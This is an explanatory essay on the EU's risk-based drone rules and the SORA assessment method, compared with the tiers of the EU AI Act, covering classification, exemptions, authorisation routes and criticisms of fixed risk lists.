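# The EU's drone categories as a template for risk-based AI regulation

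## Sorting a drone flight or an AI system into a risk tier

Since 31 December 2020, European Union rules have sorted civil drone flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the open category carry little risk and need no prior permission. Flights in the specific category need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, though a declaration is enough in standard cases. Flights in the certified category are the most dangerous and need a certified aircraft, an approved operator and, in some cases, a licensed pilot.

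The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence in force since August 2024, also has tiers, with heavier duties in the higher ones. EU institutions describe both sets of rules as risk-based, which makes the older drone system a natural source of lessons for the AI Act. But the drone rules classify flights, while the AI Act mostly classifies systems by the use their suppliers intend.

### Why weight and purpose gave way to the operation

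Until 2018, EU law covered drones weighing 150 kg or more, and member states regulated lighter ones. Truxal and Scott (2024), in *The regulation of unmanned aircraft systems in the European Union*, describe the result as a patchwork in which several countries wrote their own rules on matters such as registration, training and authorisation, which applied only within their borders. Drones under 25 kg, which were all under national jurisdiction, were developing very fast. Operators and manufacturers pressed for common rules, and in 2018 a new regulation on civil aviation gave the EU power over civil drones of any weight.

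The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's drone rules, proposed an "operation-centric" approach. This means regulating a particular use of the drone, including what it does, where, under what limits, and who is exposed. EASA's *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2017) argues that when nobody is on board, the consequences of a crash depend heavily on where it happens. A 5 kg drone that drops into a ploughed field breaks, but the same drone may kill someone if it drops into a playground.

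For a similar reason, a flight's purpose no longer affects its risk tier. EASA's *What is covered by the regulations?* explains that the rules do not distinguish between leisure and commercial flying. A wedding photographer and a hobbyist who fly the same drone at the same height over the same lawn endanger the same people. EASA considered defining model aircraft separately, perhaps as aircraft without a flight control system, but gave up because some model aircraft have one.

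The EU rules still use mass to set several thresholds in the open category, and operators who have to assess a flight's risk must still consider its purpose. Model aircraft clubs can also obtain their own authorisation. EASA gave them this option because it attributed their good safety record to their codes of conduct rather than to the type of aircraft.

### The three drone categories

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines the open category by a set of limits, all of which a flight must meet. The drone must have a take-off mass under 25 kg and stay within 120 metres of the ground. The pilot must keep it at a safe distance from people and, with narrow exceptions, in sight with the unaided eye. The drone may not carry dangerous goods, drop anything, or fly over an "assembly of people", meaning a crowd too dense for people to move out of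 the way. There is no fixed number of people that counts as an assembly. EASA's FAQ *Drones (UAS)* gives a beach on a sunny day and a shopping street during opening hours as examples.

Three subcategories within these limits require larger aircraft to stay farther from "uninvolved persons", people who are not taking part in the operation or do not know its safety instructions. A companion law on the aircraft themselves, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), creates the class labels that link a drone to a subcategory. The manufacturer affixes the label and is responsible for the drone's conformity, though some classes also require an outside assessment body. *UAS Rules and Guidance* (2025), from the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists the mass limits as 250 g for class C0, 900 g for C1, 4 kg for C2 and 25 kg for both C3 and C4.

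Subcategory A1 covers the two lightest classes, C0 and C1. A C0 drone may fly over uninvolved people but never over an assembly of people. The pilot of a C1 drone must reasonably expect not to fly over any uninvolved person, and must keep the time short if it happens. A2 is for C2 drones, which must stay at least 30 metres horizontally from uninvolved people, or 5 metres in low-speed mode once the pilot has assessed the weather, the aircraft's performance and the separation of the area. A2 pilots must also take a second theory exam. A3 covers the heavier classes and can also be used for C2 drones. A3 flights must stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial or recreational areas, and the pilot must expect to endanger no uninvolved person. Home-built drones have no class label, but the lightest can fly in A1 and the others, up to 25 kg, in A3.

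At the other end, a flight falls into the certified category if it carries people, carries dangerous goods that could put third parties at high risk in an accident, or uses an aircraft with a dimension above 3 metres to fly over assemblies of people. The competent authority, the national body that supervises operators, can also place a flight in this category if it concludes from the risk assessment that only certification would make the flight safe enough.

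A flight falls into the specific category if it breaks any one limit of the open category without reaching the certified category. A small drone flown above a festival crowd is therefore in the specific category unless the authority decides otherwise. The operator assesses the risk, usually with a stepwise method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), and the authority decides whether the proposed safeguards are sufficient to authorise the flight. For a few standard scenarios, the operator submits a declaration instead of seeking authorisation.

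### Why autonomous drones cannot fly in the open category

The pilot's duties rule out autonomous flight in the open category, although the article that sets the category's limits does not explicitly ban it. The Commission's regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A pilot in the open category must see the drone well enough to steer it away from people, obstacles and other aircraft, and must remain able to control it unless the link fails or it is a free-flight model. A pilot who is unable to intervene cannot meet those duties. Truxal and Scott reach the same conclusion from the line-of-sight rule alone.

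EASA adds the practical reason that autonomous drones need more verification than the open category's system can provide. That system relies on product labels and fixed limits, and no authority reviews the flight beforehand. In the specific category, the authority can ask for stronger proof, so autonomous flights are possible there, as they are in the certified category.

EASA's explanation also describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies. The legal definition does not depend on whether a drone uses AI, so a drone that relies heavily on machine learning can stay in the open category if the pilot can take over, and even a simple drone is excluded if the pilot cannot. In all three categories, a drone can fly automatically along a route the operator has programmed in advance, as long as the pilot can take over.

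### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the company or body that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, who uses the system. A system's classification depends mostly on its intended purpose, the use for which the provider supplies it.

The top tier is a list of banned practices, such as social scoring. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to add two more: making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and making child sexual abuse material. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

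The tier below the bans is high-risk, and an AI system can fall into it in two ways. The first is through product law. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if that law requires a third party to assess the product. AI in medical devices is the usual example. The 2026 amendment narrowed this rule so that software used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

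The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Providers of systems classified by either route must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Lawmakers have postponed these requirements to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products.

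Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or polishes work that a person has already finished. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) mentions tools that find duplicates in a dataset or improve the language of a text. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies. The provider judges whether the exemption applies, records the reasoning before the system goes on the market and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, but the provider does not need their approval.

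Transparency duties apply across these tiers. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark synthetic images, sound and text. All other systems are minimal risk, and the Act requires little for them beyond support for staff training in AI.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules. Every provider must document its model for companies that build on it and keep a copyright policy, though the requirements are somewhat lighter for open-source releases. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce such risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The provider may contest the presumption.

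This part of the Act most resembles the old 150 kg line, since it classifies the object and not its use. Ebers objects that risk also depends on context, architecture and the quality of training, that smaller models can be just as risky, and that France and Germany lobbied over the threshold to keep their own start-ups beneath it. But the provider of a general-purpose model cannot know every use that others will find for it, so classifying the model by use is difficult at that stage. Ebers also notes that these uses are unforeseeable, but treats this as a reason to doubt the duties.

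### Where AI law hands over to aviation law

AI that helps to fly a drone falls mostly outside these rules. Civil aviation law is listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI systems that are high-risk because of a Section B product. The main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The 2024 Act applied that duty to the Commission's powers over drones, among others. The 2026 amendment extended it to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, which the online guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces. Aviation authorities keep their own procedures for assessment and enforcement.

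Ebers counts the exclusion of drones among the Act's oddities, given how dangerous they can be. Aviation law already requires an authorisation or a certificate for risky flights, which weakens this criticism. But it is still partly right, because "taking into account" the AI-specific requirements is a looser duty than applying them directly, and they reach drone operators only as the Commission writes them into aviation rules.

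The handover to aviation law also applies only to AI systems classified as high-risk through product-safety law. If a police force mounts facial recognition on a drone, aviation law governs the flight, but the recognition software can still be high-risk or banned under the AI Act.

### How the two ways of sorting differ

| | Drone rules | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the law classifies | One operation, with its place, limits and exposed people | An AI system, mainly by intended purpose; general-purpose models separately, by capability and compute |
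| Who classifies | The operator, though the authority can require certification | Lawmakers write the lists; the provider applies them |
| Whether mitigation matters | It can change the category, and it shapes what the operator must prove | It seldom changes the tier; most high-risk duties apply regardless |
| Whether an authority approves before use | No in the open category; usually yes in the specific category; yes in the certified category | Usually no |

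A surveyor flies a 3 kg camera drone with a C2 label 40 metres above a barn, keeping it in sight and 50 metres away from everyone else. This flight is in subcategory A2 of the open category, so it needs no prior authorisation. If the surveyor sends the same drone along 6 km of power line, far out of sight, the flight falls in the specific category and needs a risk assessment and an authorisation first. The surveyor could do the same job with the same drone in the open category by walking beside the line, inspecting it in short stretches within view and keeping the required distance from other people.

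A manufacturer might use a text-matching program to pair fault reports with pages of a repair manual. No list in the AI Act covers that use, so the system is minimal-risk. An employer might use the same program to score job applications against a vacancy. Recruitment is a listed use, and scoring applicants involves profiling, which rules out the exemption. The system is therefore high-risk, however many posts the employer fills and even if a recruiter rereads every application.

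If the supplier never intended the program for recruitment, the employer who repurposes it legally becomes the provider, with the provider's duties. The original supplier must help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The AI Act therefore accounts for a change in the kind of use, but hardly at all for the conditions around it.

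In some cases, mitigation does affect how an AI system is classified. A provider can sometimes qualify for the exemption by redesigning a system to do only a preparatory or procedural task. Under the two bans added in 2026, precautions can determine whether a product is lawful at all. If a system was not meant to produce the forbidden images but foreseeably can, the ban on supplying it applies only if the provider has failed to build in reasonable and adequate safeguards. This approach is closer to the drone rules than anything in the high-risk lists.

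For most listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body, which is not normally a public authority. The European Parliament and Council made the Commission responsible for any third-party assessment the Act requires for certain systems supervised by its AI Office. Police use of live facial recognition in public places is the closest equivalent to a drone flight that needs authorisation, because a court or an independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance.

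### The dispute over fixed lists

Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, argues that the AI Act is not truly risk-based, because it assigns risk to typical cases in advance instead of examining each actual case. As a result, some systems that threaten nobody are subject to heavy duties, while some that could do harm are subject to few. For example, a care robot that chats with elderly people and is not a medical device may affect their health and state of mind, yet it faces little beyond transparency rules. The list of high-risk systems also has to be updated as the technology quickly changes. And because the duty to manage risk applies only once a system is legally classed as high-risk, providers mostly mitigate risks that lawmakers have already assumed.

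Ebers also doubts the basis of the list. When the Commission proposed the Act, it conceded that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Neither the Commission nor the later negotiators explained how they had chosen the listed areas, and Ebers calls the outcome "largely arbitrary". The paper had support from CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies with an interest in lighter rules, and it predates the 2026 amendment, which partly addressed the complaint about over-broad product rules. Neither fact affects the complaint that the choice of areas was never explained.

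Lists are still useful because a company can read Annex III before it spends money on development and know roughly where it stands. A case-by-case test gives an answer later, and two assessors may disagree. EASA faced the same problem when it drafted the certified category. Defining the category by risk criteria alone would have required a detailed investigation to determine whether a flight needed certification, so EASA proposed adding a "top-down approach defining clear-cut cases". The list of certified operations came from this approach.

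Lists also limit self-serving judgement. A provider has an obvious reason to rate its own product's risk low. A drone operator in the specific category has the same incentive, but an authority reads the operator's assessment before the drone takes off. Under the AI Act's exemption, nobody outside the company has to read the provider's assessment. If the Act replaced its lists with individual assessments and changed nothing else, it would mostly rely on providers to judge their own products.

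The drone rules also use predefined categories. A 26 kg drone over an empty moor is outside the open category however harmless the flight, and Ebers's complaint about typical cases would apply quite well to that limit. But the drone operator then gets an individual assessment that takes the emptiness of the moor into account, whereas the provider of a listed AI system gets a standard set of duties. The provider can argue from the facts of its case only through an exemption that it applies to itself.

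## Assessing one drone operation in the middle tier

Operators in the specific category normally assess a flight's risks with a method called SORA. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote it with help from staff at drone companies such as Wing and DJI. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out the current version, 2.5, and EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) adapts it for the EU.

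SORA has ten steps. The operator describes the flight, scores the danger to people on the ground and to crewed aircraft, and combines the scores into a grade from I to VI, the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL). At a higher SAIL, the operator must do more to keep the drone under control and prove more thoroughly that they have done so. The remaining steps cover keeping the drone inside its area, meeting 17 safety objectives and compiling a file of evidence.

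### The target behind the scores

JARUS chose a safety target under which drones would put uninvolved people at no greater risk than crewed aviation does. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, it is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep clear of each other by eye, and fewer than one per billion flight hours where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

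One point on SORA's ground scale stands for roughly a tenfold change in risk. The rows of the official table are levels of population density, and most cover places about ten times as crowded as the row above. The columns group drones by size and top speed, and the area in which a crash could kill someone also grows tenfold from one column to the next, from 6.5 square metres for a drone up to 1 metre across to 65 for one up to 3 metres and 650 for one up to 8 metres. A safety measure that cuts the risk by about 90% generally lowers the score by one point, and one that cuts it by about 99% lowers it by two.

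### Scoring a delivery flight over a suburb

One example is a delivery drone that is 2.5 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. It flies beyond the pilot's sight over a suburb with about 3,000 people per square kilometre.

The operator starts by mapping where the drone will fly. They add a margin around the planned route in which the crew can still correct an error, then a buffer on the ground around that where the drone should come down if the crew loses control. EASA defines loss of control broadly, to include any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence". The operator then looks up the population density across the whole area and uses the highest figure, not the average.

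The drone fits the table's column for aircraft up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second. At a population density of 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre, this column gives an initial ground risk class of 6, on a scale from 1 to 10. A drone of the same size that could reach 40 metres per second would fall in the next column and score 7. Planning to fly slowly does not lower the initial score, because a drone may speed up if it goes out of control.

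### Softening a crash and proving that it works

The operator can lower the ground score with measures that expose fewer people or make a crash less deadly, such as fitting a parachute. SORA grades each measure on its integrity, meaning how much it reduces the risk, and its assurance, meaning how well the operator can prove that reduction. The measure's overall grade, its robustness, is the lower of the two.

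A parachute that cuts the risk by 99% earns two points only if EASA has verified the claim in a design verification report. If the designer has good test evidence but no such report, the parachute earns one point. If the operator merely declares that the parachute works, it earns no points.

Even one point requires more than a successful drop test. No single failure may both bring the drone down and disable the parachute. The operator must also have validated procedures and a trained crew, and must check whether the parachute changes the size of the ground buffer. Designers can use crash-test research to estimate how many deaths a softer landing would prevent. EASA cites an estimate that an impact with a 30% chance of causing serious injury has about a 10% chance of causing death.

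The parachute alone lowers the ground score from 6 to 5 or 4. Over a suburb, the operator can often take another point off because most people are indoors. This credit is based on research showing that people generally spend at most 10% of their time outside. For a drone under 25 kg, a declaration is usually enough to claim it.

### Scoring the danger to other aircraft

SORA sorts airspace into four air risk classes, from a to d, by how often a drone would typically meet crewed aircraft. A decision tree from Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, covers flights below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace away from airports. It puts most of them in class b over rural areas and class c over urban ones. Since EASA's definition of a populated area includes residential settlements, the airspace over the suburb starts in class c.

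These classes are generalisations and sometimes fit a flight badly. In *On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations*, Habibi, Rao and colleagues (2023) describe research drones they flew on 30-metre tethers at the University of Luxembourg. The flights fell into class d because an airport was nearby, even though crewed aircraft could not fly below 150 metres there.

An operator can argue for a lower class by restricting the flight in advance. *Annex C*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on this step, describes restrictions that control the type of crewed aircraft nearby, how often the drone meets them or how long it is exposed to them. An authority can also publish a map that assigns a class directly. Suppose the delivery company shows that air traffic over the suburb is light, and the authority accepts class b.

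The drone still needs a way to avoid the few aircraft that appear. In class b, the pilot can use fairly simple equipment to detect traffic and then, in most cases, descend rapidly. Requirements are stricter in classes c and d. If a pilot or observers can watch the drone and the surrounding sky, that is sufficient in every class.

### From two scores to a SAIL

The final ground score and the air risk class together determine the SAIL.

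| Air risk class | Ground score 2 or lower | Ground score 3 | Ground score 4 | Ground score 5 | Ground score 6 | Ground score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Class b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Class c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| Class d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

In effect, the more serious of the two dangers sets the grade. Without a parachute, the suburban flight has a ground score of 6 and is in class b, which puts it at SAIL V. A one-point parachute lowers it to SAIL IV and a two-point parachute to SAIL III. If the authority had kept the flight in class c, the two-point parachute would have lowered it no further than the one-point parachute, because no flight in that class can go below SAIL IV.

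The designer's obligations depend on the operation's SAIL. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate from EASA, as a conventional aircraft does. At SAIL IV, it needs a design verification report from EASA. At SAIL III and below, the national authority may accept the designer's declaration that the drone complies, although a parachute that lowers the ground risk score by two points still needs its own EASA report.

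### The same drone over farmland and a dense city

If the drone flies elsewhere, the size column stays the same and only the population row changes. The table below assumes air class b everywhere, and the operator would have to justify that class over both the city and the suburb.

| Place | People per km² | Initial ground score | SAIL, no parachute | SAIL, one-point parachute | SAIL, two-point parachute |
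|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large farm parcels | Under 5 | 3 | II | II | II |
| Small farms | 5 to 50 | 4 | III | II | II |
| Suburb | About 3,000 | 6 | V | IV | III |
| Dense city | 5,000 to 50,000 | 7 | VI | V | IV |

Over large farms, the parachute makes no difference to the grade, because the air risk alone requires SAIL II. Over the city, the flight stays at SAIL IV even with the better parachute. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) applied version 2.0 to an urban medical delivery drone in air class c and reached a similarly high grade of SAIL V, or SAIL VI without an emergency response plan. Version 2.5 no longer gives points for such a plan.

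SORA does not cover flights with a final ground score above 7. Over a crowd denser than 50,000 people per square kilometre, the delivery drone has an initial score of 8, so the operator needs a measure that lowers it by at least one point. SORA gives no score for an 8-metre drone over the same crowd. If a flight falls outside SORA's limits, the operator can change the flight or the aircraft and start the assessment again, or apply under the certified category.

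### Keeping the drone in its area

A runaway drone could crash outside the area the operator has assessed. SORA therefore also covers the neighbouring land, out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For the delivery drone, that distance is 5.4 km. The operator uses the average population density for this land, because the drone could head in any direction.

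The required containment, meaning the safeguards that stop a fly-away, can be low, medium or high. With the two-point parachute, the suburban flight is at SAIL III. Low containment is then enough if nearby buildings offer shelter, the neighbouring land averages under 50,000 people per square kilometre, and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 is within 1 km.

A lower SAIL can require stronger containment, because operations at that level are allowed to lose control more often. The farmland flight at SAIL II needs medium containment if the land around it averages between 5,000 and 50,000 people per square kilometre, even with shelter. High containment can enlarge the buffer on the ground. If the larger buffer includes a more crowded area, the operator has to recalculate the ground score.

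### Safety objectives and the evidence file

The 17 safety objectives cover the operator's organisation, the design of the drone, maintenance, crew training, procedures, outside services, human error and bad weather. At SAIL I, the operator must show compliance with eight of them, all at low robustness. At SAIL VI, it must meet all 17 at high robustness. The robustness required for operational procedures rises from low at SAIL I to medium at SAIL II and high from SAIL III onwards.

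The objective for the design of essential components shows how integrity and assurance rise together. It first applies at SAIL IV, where the design should help keep losses of control below one per 10,000 flight hours. The limit falls to one per 100,000 hours at SAIL V and one per million at SAIL VI. The required proof also rises, from a design verification report at SAIL IV to a type certificate at SAIL V and VI.

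For most objectives, low assurance means that the operator declares compliance, although the authority may ask for evidence. Medium assurance usually means that the operator submits the evidence, and high assurance means that the authority or a body it designates verifies the claim.

The last step is to compile a "comprehensive safety portfolio", which contains the description of the flight, the scores, the claims behind them and the evidence for each claim. A table called a compliance matrix links each requirement to the document that shows it is met. EASA advises operators to have the authority check their scores before collecting this evidence, since a mistake in the ground score could change the SAIL and most of what follows. If the evidence is too weak, the operator must find more, add safeguards, or change the drone or the flight.

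### Coarse scores and uncertain population data

A suburb with 600 people per square kilometre gets the same score as one with 4,900. A drone 1.01 metres across falls in the column for 3-metre drones, where the assumed crash area is ten times that of a 1-metre drone. Operators who think a column misrepresents their aircraft may calculate its crash area themselves, using methods from EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024).

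The grades also match the safety target only approximately. At 3,000 people per square kilometre, the delivery drone's 65-square-metre crash area contains about 0.2 people on average. SAIL V allows one loss of control per 100,000 flight hours. If every loss of control killed everyone in the crash area, that rate would cause about two deaths per million hours, twice the target. Roofs would protect most people, but an operator who claims the point for shelter gets a lower SAIL.

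The ground score depends heavily on the population map. Cernan, Denele and Markert point out in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* that a finer map can raise the score even when the population stays the same. A single home with four people gives a density of 4 per square kilometre on a map with 1 km squares, but 100 on the 200-metre squares recommended for low flights. Over large farms, the finer map would raise the delivery drone's ground score from 3 to 5 and its SAIL from II to IV.

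Employees of a consultancy and a drone operator wrote the article. Both companies have an interest in lower scores, but the arithmetic is correct. The article proposes letting operators average the most crowded squares with their neighbours. EASA's later text keeps both the small squares and the rule that the highest density counts. One reason to use the highest density is that averaging along a route would hide the danger to the people in its most crowded part.

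Maps can also make a flight look safer than it is. EASA warns that maps based on census data may show shopping and industrial areas as empty, although people fill them during the day. Authorities may require operators to correct for this, and operators who find an error may submit better data.

### Expert judgement and the harms left out

In *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations* (2020), Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh at Delft University of Technology described SORA 2.0 as an expert-based process that produced qualitative levels of risk. JARUS had published equations as the basis for SORA but had not explained how its steps used them.

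Version 2.5 partly addresses this criticism with a mathematical model for the ground scores. The air classes are still qualitative, and in 2024 JARUS listed the annex on their theoretical basis as "in preparation". The safety objectives also come from experts' experience, and EASA deliberately uses terms such as "reasonably practicable" to leave room for judgement. That helps with unusual aircraft, but two competent assessors could disagree about what these terms require.

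SORA counts only deaths among people who are not involved in the operation. It leaves out non-fatal injuries, invasions of privacy, environmental damage and harm to critical infrastructure. JARUS chose deaths because they are clearly defined, easy to count and almost always reported. Damage to infrastructure is harder to quantify, and concern about it varies by country. Authorities can consider other harms separately, but a camera drone operation with a low SAIL can still invade people's privacy.

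### Why JARUS chose a common scale

JARUS deliberately kept the scale simple. According to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the procedures for conventional aircraft were too burdensome for drones, and existing drone rules differed between countries. JARUS wanted one method that authorities everywhere could use. Jiang and colleagues report that it considered a full numerical risk assessment of every flight in the specific category unrealistic. A shared scale also lets operators and authorities spend most of their effort on the riskiest flights.

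These are good reasons to accept rough scores, especially as JARUS tried to make its assumptions cautious and operators can challenge some of them with better data. But they don't address the main finding of Jiang and colleagues, that the rules ignore how risk accumulates when many flights pass over the same people. SORA 2.5 still sets its target per flight hour, so a delivery network that flew a million hours a year over one city could meet the target and still kill almost one person there each year. EASA asks authorities to consider cumulative risk when an operator argues that people are exposed only briefly, but the scores do not change with the number of flights.

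## Authorising operations, and where the drone rules have run into trouble

An operator planning a flight in the specific category does not always need a full SORA. EU rules offer two shorter routes for common types of flight, and a certificate that lets an organisation approve its own flights. Operators have used this system since the end of 2020, and EASA now wants to rewrite parts of it because approving fairly safe flights takes too much work.

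### Four routes through the specific category

According to Habibi and colleagues, an operator should first check whether a standard scenario covers the flight and, if so, use it. If not, EASA may have published a predefined risk assessment for the flight. The operator needs a full SORA only if neither exists.

A standard scenario is a type of flight whose conditions the Commission has fixed in law. The first of the two scenarios covers flights within the pilot's sight over ground that the operator has cleared of uninvolved people, even in a town. The second covers flights up to 2 km from the pilot, with observers watching the sky, over cleared ground in a sparsely populated area. Both require a drone with the right class label. The operator declares that it meets the conditions and can fly once the authority confirms that the declaration is complete.

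For a predefined risk assessment, EASA has already worked through SORA for a common type of flight. The operator shows that it meets the listed conditions but still needs the authority to authorise the operation. Some of these assessments closely match the standard scenarios but accept drones without a class label. EASA can also widen the assessments without a change in the law. sUAS News' *Regular update of the AMC and GM to Regulations (EU) 2019/945* (2023) reports that EASA extended one of them to agricultural flights.

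The light UAS (unmanned aircraft system) operator certificate is for organisations that fly often and change their operations frequently. An organisation must show that it can manage safety and assess risk itself. The authority can then allow it to approve its own operations within stated limits. According to the security company Cyviation, EU rules now require operators to report flights that exceed those limits.

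| Route | What the operator submits | What the authority does first |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scenario | A declaration | Confirms that the declaration is complete |
| Predefined risk assessment | Proof that the flight meets EASA's conditions | Checks the application and authorises the operation |
| Full SORA | Risk scores and a file of evidence | Reviews the assessment and authorises the operation |
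| Light UAS operator certificate | Proof that the organisation can manage its own safety | Approves the organisation, which then authorises its own flights |

EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) allows an authority that lacks expertise to ask an outside body for a recommendation and then make the decision itself. If the outside body meets the stricter requirements for a "qualified entity" in aviation law, the authority can let it issue authorisations.

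### Flying in another member state

To use its authorisation abroad, an operator must send the host country's authority a copy of it and the planned locations, under Article 13 of the Commission's 2019 regulation on drone operations. It must also describe any changes to its safeguards that the local airspace, terrain, population or climate require. The host authority must check these local safeguards "without undue delay", though the article sets no number of days, and it does not repeat the whole assessment. An operator using a standard scenario has to send only its declaration and the home authority's confirmation.

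National rules still differ in other ways. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), Germany requires liability insurance, Italy requires a visible QR code with the operator's registration number, and France enforces its own flight zones. Authorities have also read SORA differently. When EASA (2024) consulted on the new version, it conceded that the existing one was open to interpretation and therefore hard to apply uniformly across member states.

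Some of the confusion comes from local law. For *The Chaotic State of UK Drone Regulation* (2022), McLachlan, Dube and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to every English council and searched the councils' websites for drone rules. They found overlapping and badly worded byelaws, and parks where a hobbyist could not easily find out whether flying was allowed. The UK had kept the EU's drone rules after leaving the EU, but those rules had never replaced the local law behind these problems.

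### A delayed start and late standards

The drone rules were due to apply from 1 July 2020. EASA's *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?* (2020) explains that COVID-19 delayed the start until 31 December. From that day, operators had to register and authorities could authorise flights in the specific category.

Class labels took much longer. Manufacturers usually show that a product complies with EU law by following harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. The Commission adopted its requirements for drones in 2019, but around 2024 EASA had only one published standard in the series. It expected the full set by the end of that year, and expected the official references, which give the standards their legal effect, in 2025. In the meantime, it suggested that manufacturers work from drafts.

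Manufacturers could still get a label without the standards, but it was harder. For classes C1, C2 and C3, an outside assessment body must examine the design or the manufacturer's quality system. Without a standard, manufacturers have to persuade that body that their own tests are good enough. The Commission's guide to the product rules also came late. The Commission's *Unmanned aircraft* page dates version 1.0 to May 2026, seven years after the regulation.

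The transition period for using drones without labels was originally due to end on 1 January 2023, but the Commission extended it by a year. It also moved the start of the standard scenarios from December 2021 to January 2024, because they require labelled drones. For the first three years of the rules, operators could not use the EU's simplest route through the specific category, and many relied on national scenarios instead.

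By February 2026, EASA's list of labelled drones had 66 entries. EASA adds a drone when the manufacturer sends in its declaration of conformity, and warns that a listing is not proof of compliance. DroneXL therefore overstates what the list means when it calls these drones "EU-approved".

### The wait for SORA 2.5

JARUS released SORA 2.5 in May 2024. EASA asked its advisory bodies to comment on its European version that November and adopted it in autumn 2025, well over a year after the release. The British regulator had introduced its own version in April 2025.

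EASA wanted the update because version 2.0 described population density only in words, which made the ground score hard to determine. Its containment conditions were also too rigid, and operators found the text difficult to follow.

EASA describes its changes as limited. It removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements because it considered them disproportionate, though it still recommends a check for vulnerabilities above SAIL III. It also spelled out which body checks what, since EU law makes EASA responsible for design and national authorities responsible for operations and training. JARUS had already held a public consultation in which European companies took part. The second round helped fit the method to EU law, but operators meanwhile had to keep using a text that EASA considered unclear.

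### Two applications

The research flights by Habibi and colleagues in Luxembourg show how much work a low-risk operation could require under version 2.0. The team wanted to fly its tethered drones on campus, within sight and at up to 2 metres per second. It closed off the area with barricades, blocked building entrances in the flight zone, and placed one observer on the ground and another on a roof.

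These precautions gave the flights a ground score of 2, but air risk class d would still have meant SAIL VI. The team argued that crewed aircraft could not fly low enough to reach the drones, and offered to notify the nearby airport before flying. This lowered the air risk class by two steps and the grade to SAIL II. The assessment reflected the facts of the case only because the applicants knew which argument to make.

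The team found the description of the operation hardest to write, and had to revise it each time they added a safeguard. They also had to write checklists, a logbook, a training manual and data protection procedures that the SORA guidance did not explicitly request. They found much of the guidance vague and had no examples showing what evidence would be enough. They were flying customised drones, so a company using a common model would probably have found it easier. They do not say how long the authorisation took.

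A Spanish case shows how much work a more ambitious operation can require under version 2.5. In July 2026, the operator CATUAV announced the country's first authorisation at SAIL III, for urban deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. Its press release, reproduced by sUAS News as *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain's First SAIL III Authorization* (2026), refers to "nearly a year of intensive work" with the aviation authority and RigiTech, the drone's manufacturer. Medical deliveries in southern Catalonia are likely to be among the first uses.

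The process took almost a year, even though SAIL III does not normally require EASA to review the drone's design. But this was a first case, and the authority was applying new guidance that it had partly developed with industry. Later applicants can build on that work. The press release does not break down the year, so the authority's review may have taken only a small part of it.

### How many authorisations, and how long they take

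There appear to be no published EU-wide figures for waiting times. EASA calls the approval process for low-risk flights "lengthy" but gives no average.

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category* cites a survey of 11 EASA member states, which had a total of 2,486 active authorisations. Of these, 496 were for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Member states reported that only 89 of the 496 related to economically viable operations. These were concentrated in Germany and Norway, where EASA says particular circumstances help.

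EASA has 31 member states, so the survey does not give a European total. It also counts authorisations, each of which can cover many flights. Even so, the number of commercially useful long-distance operations is small for a system that had been running for over five years.

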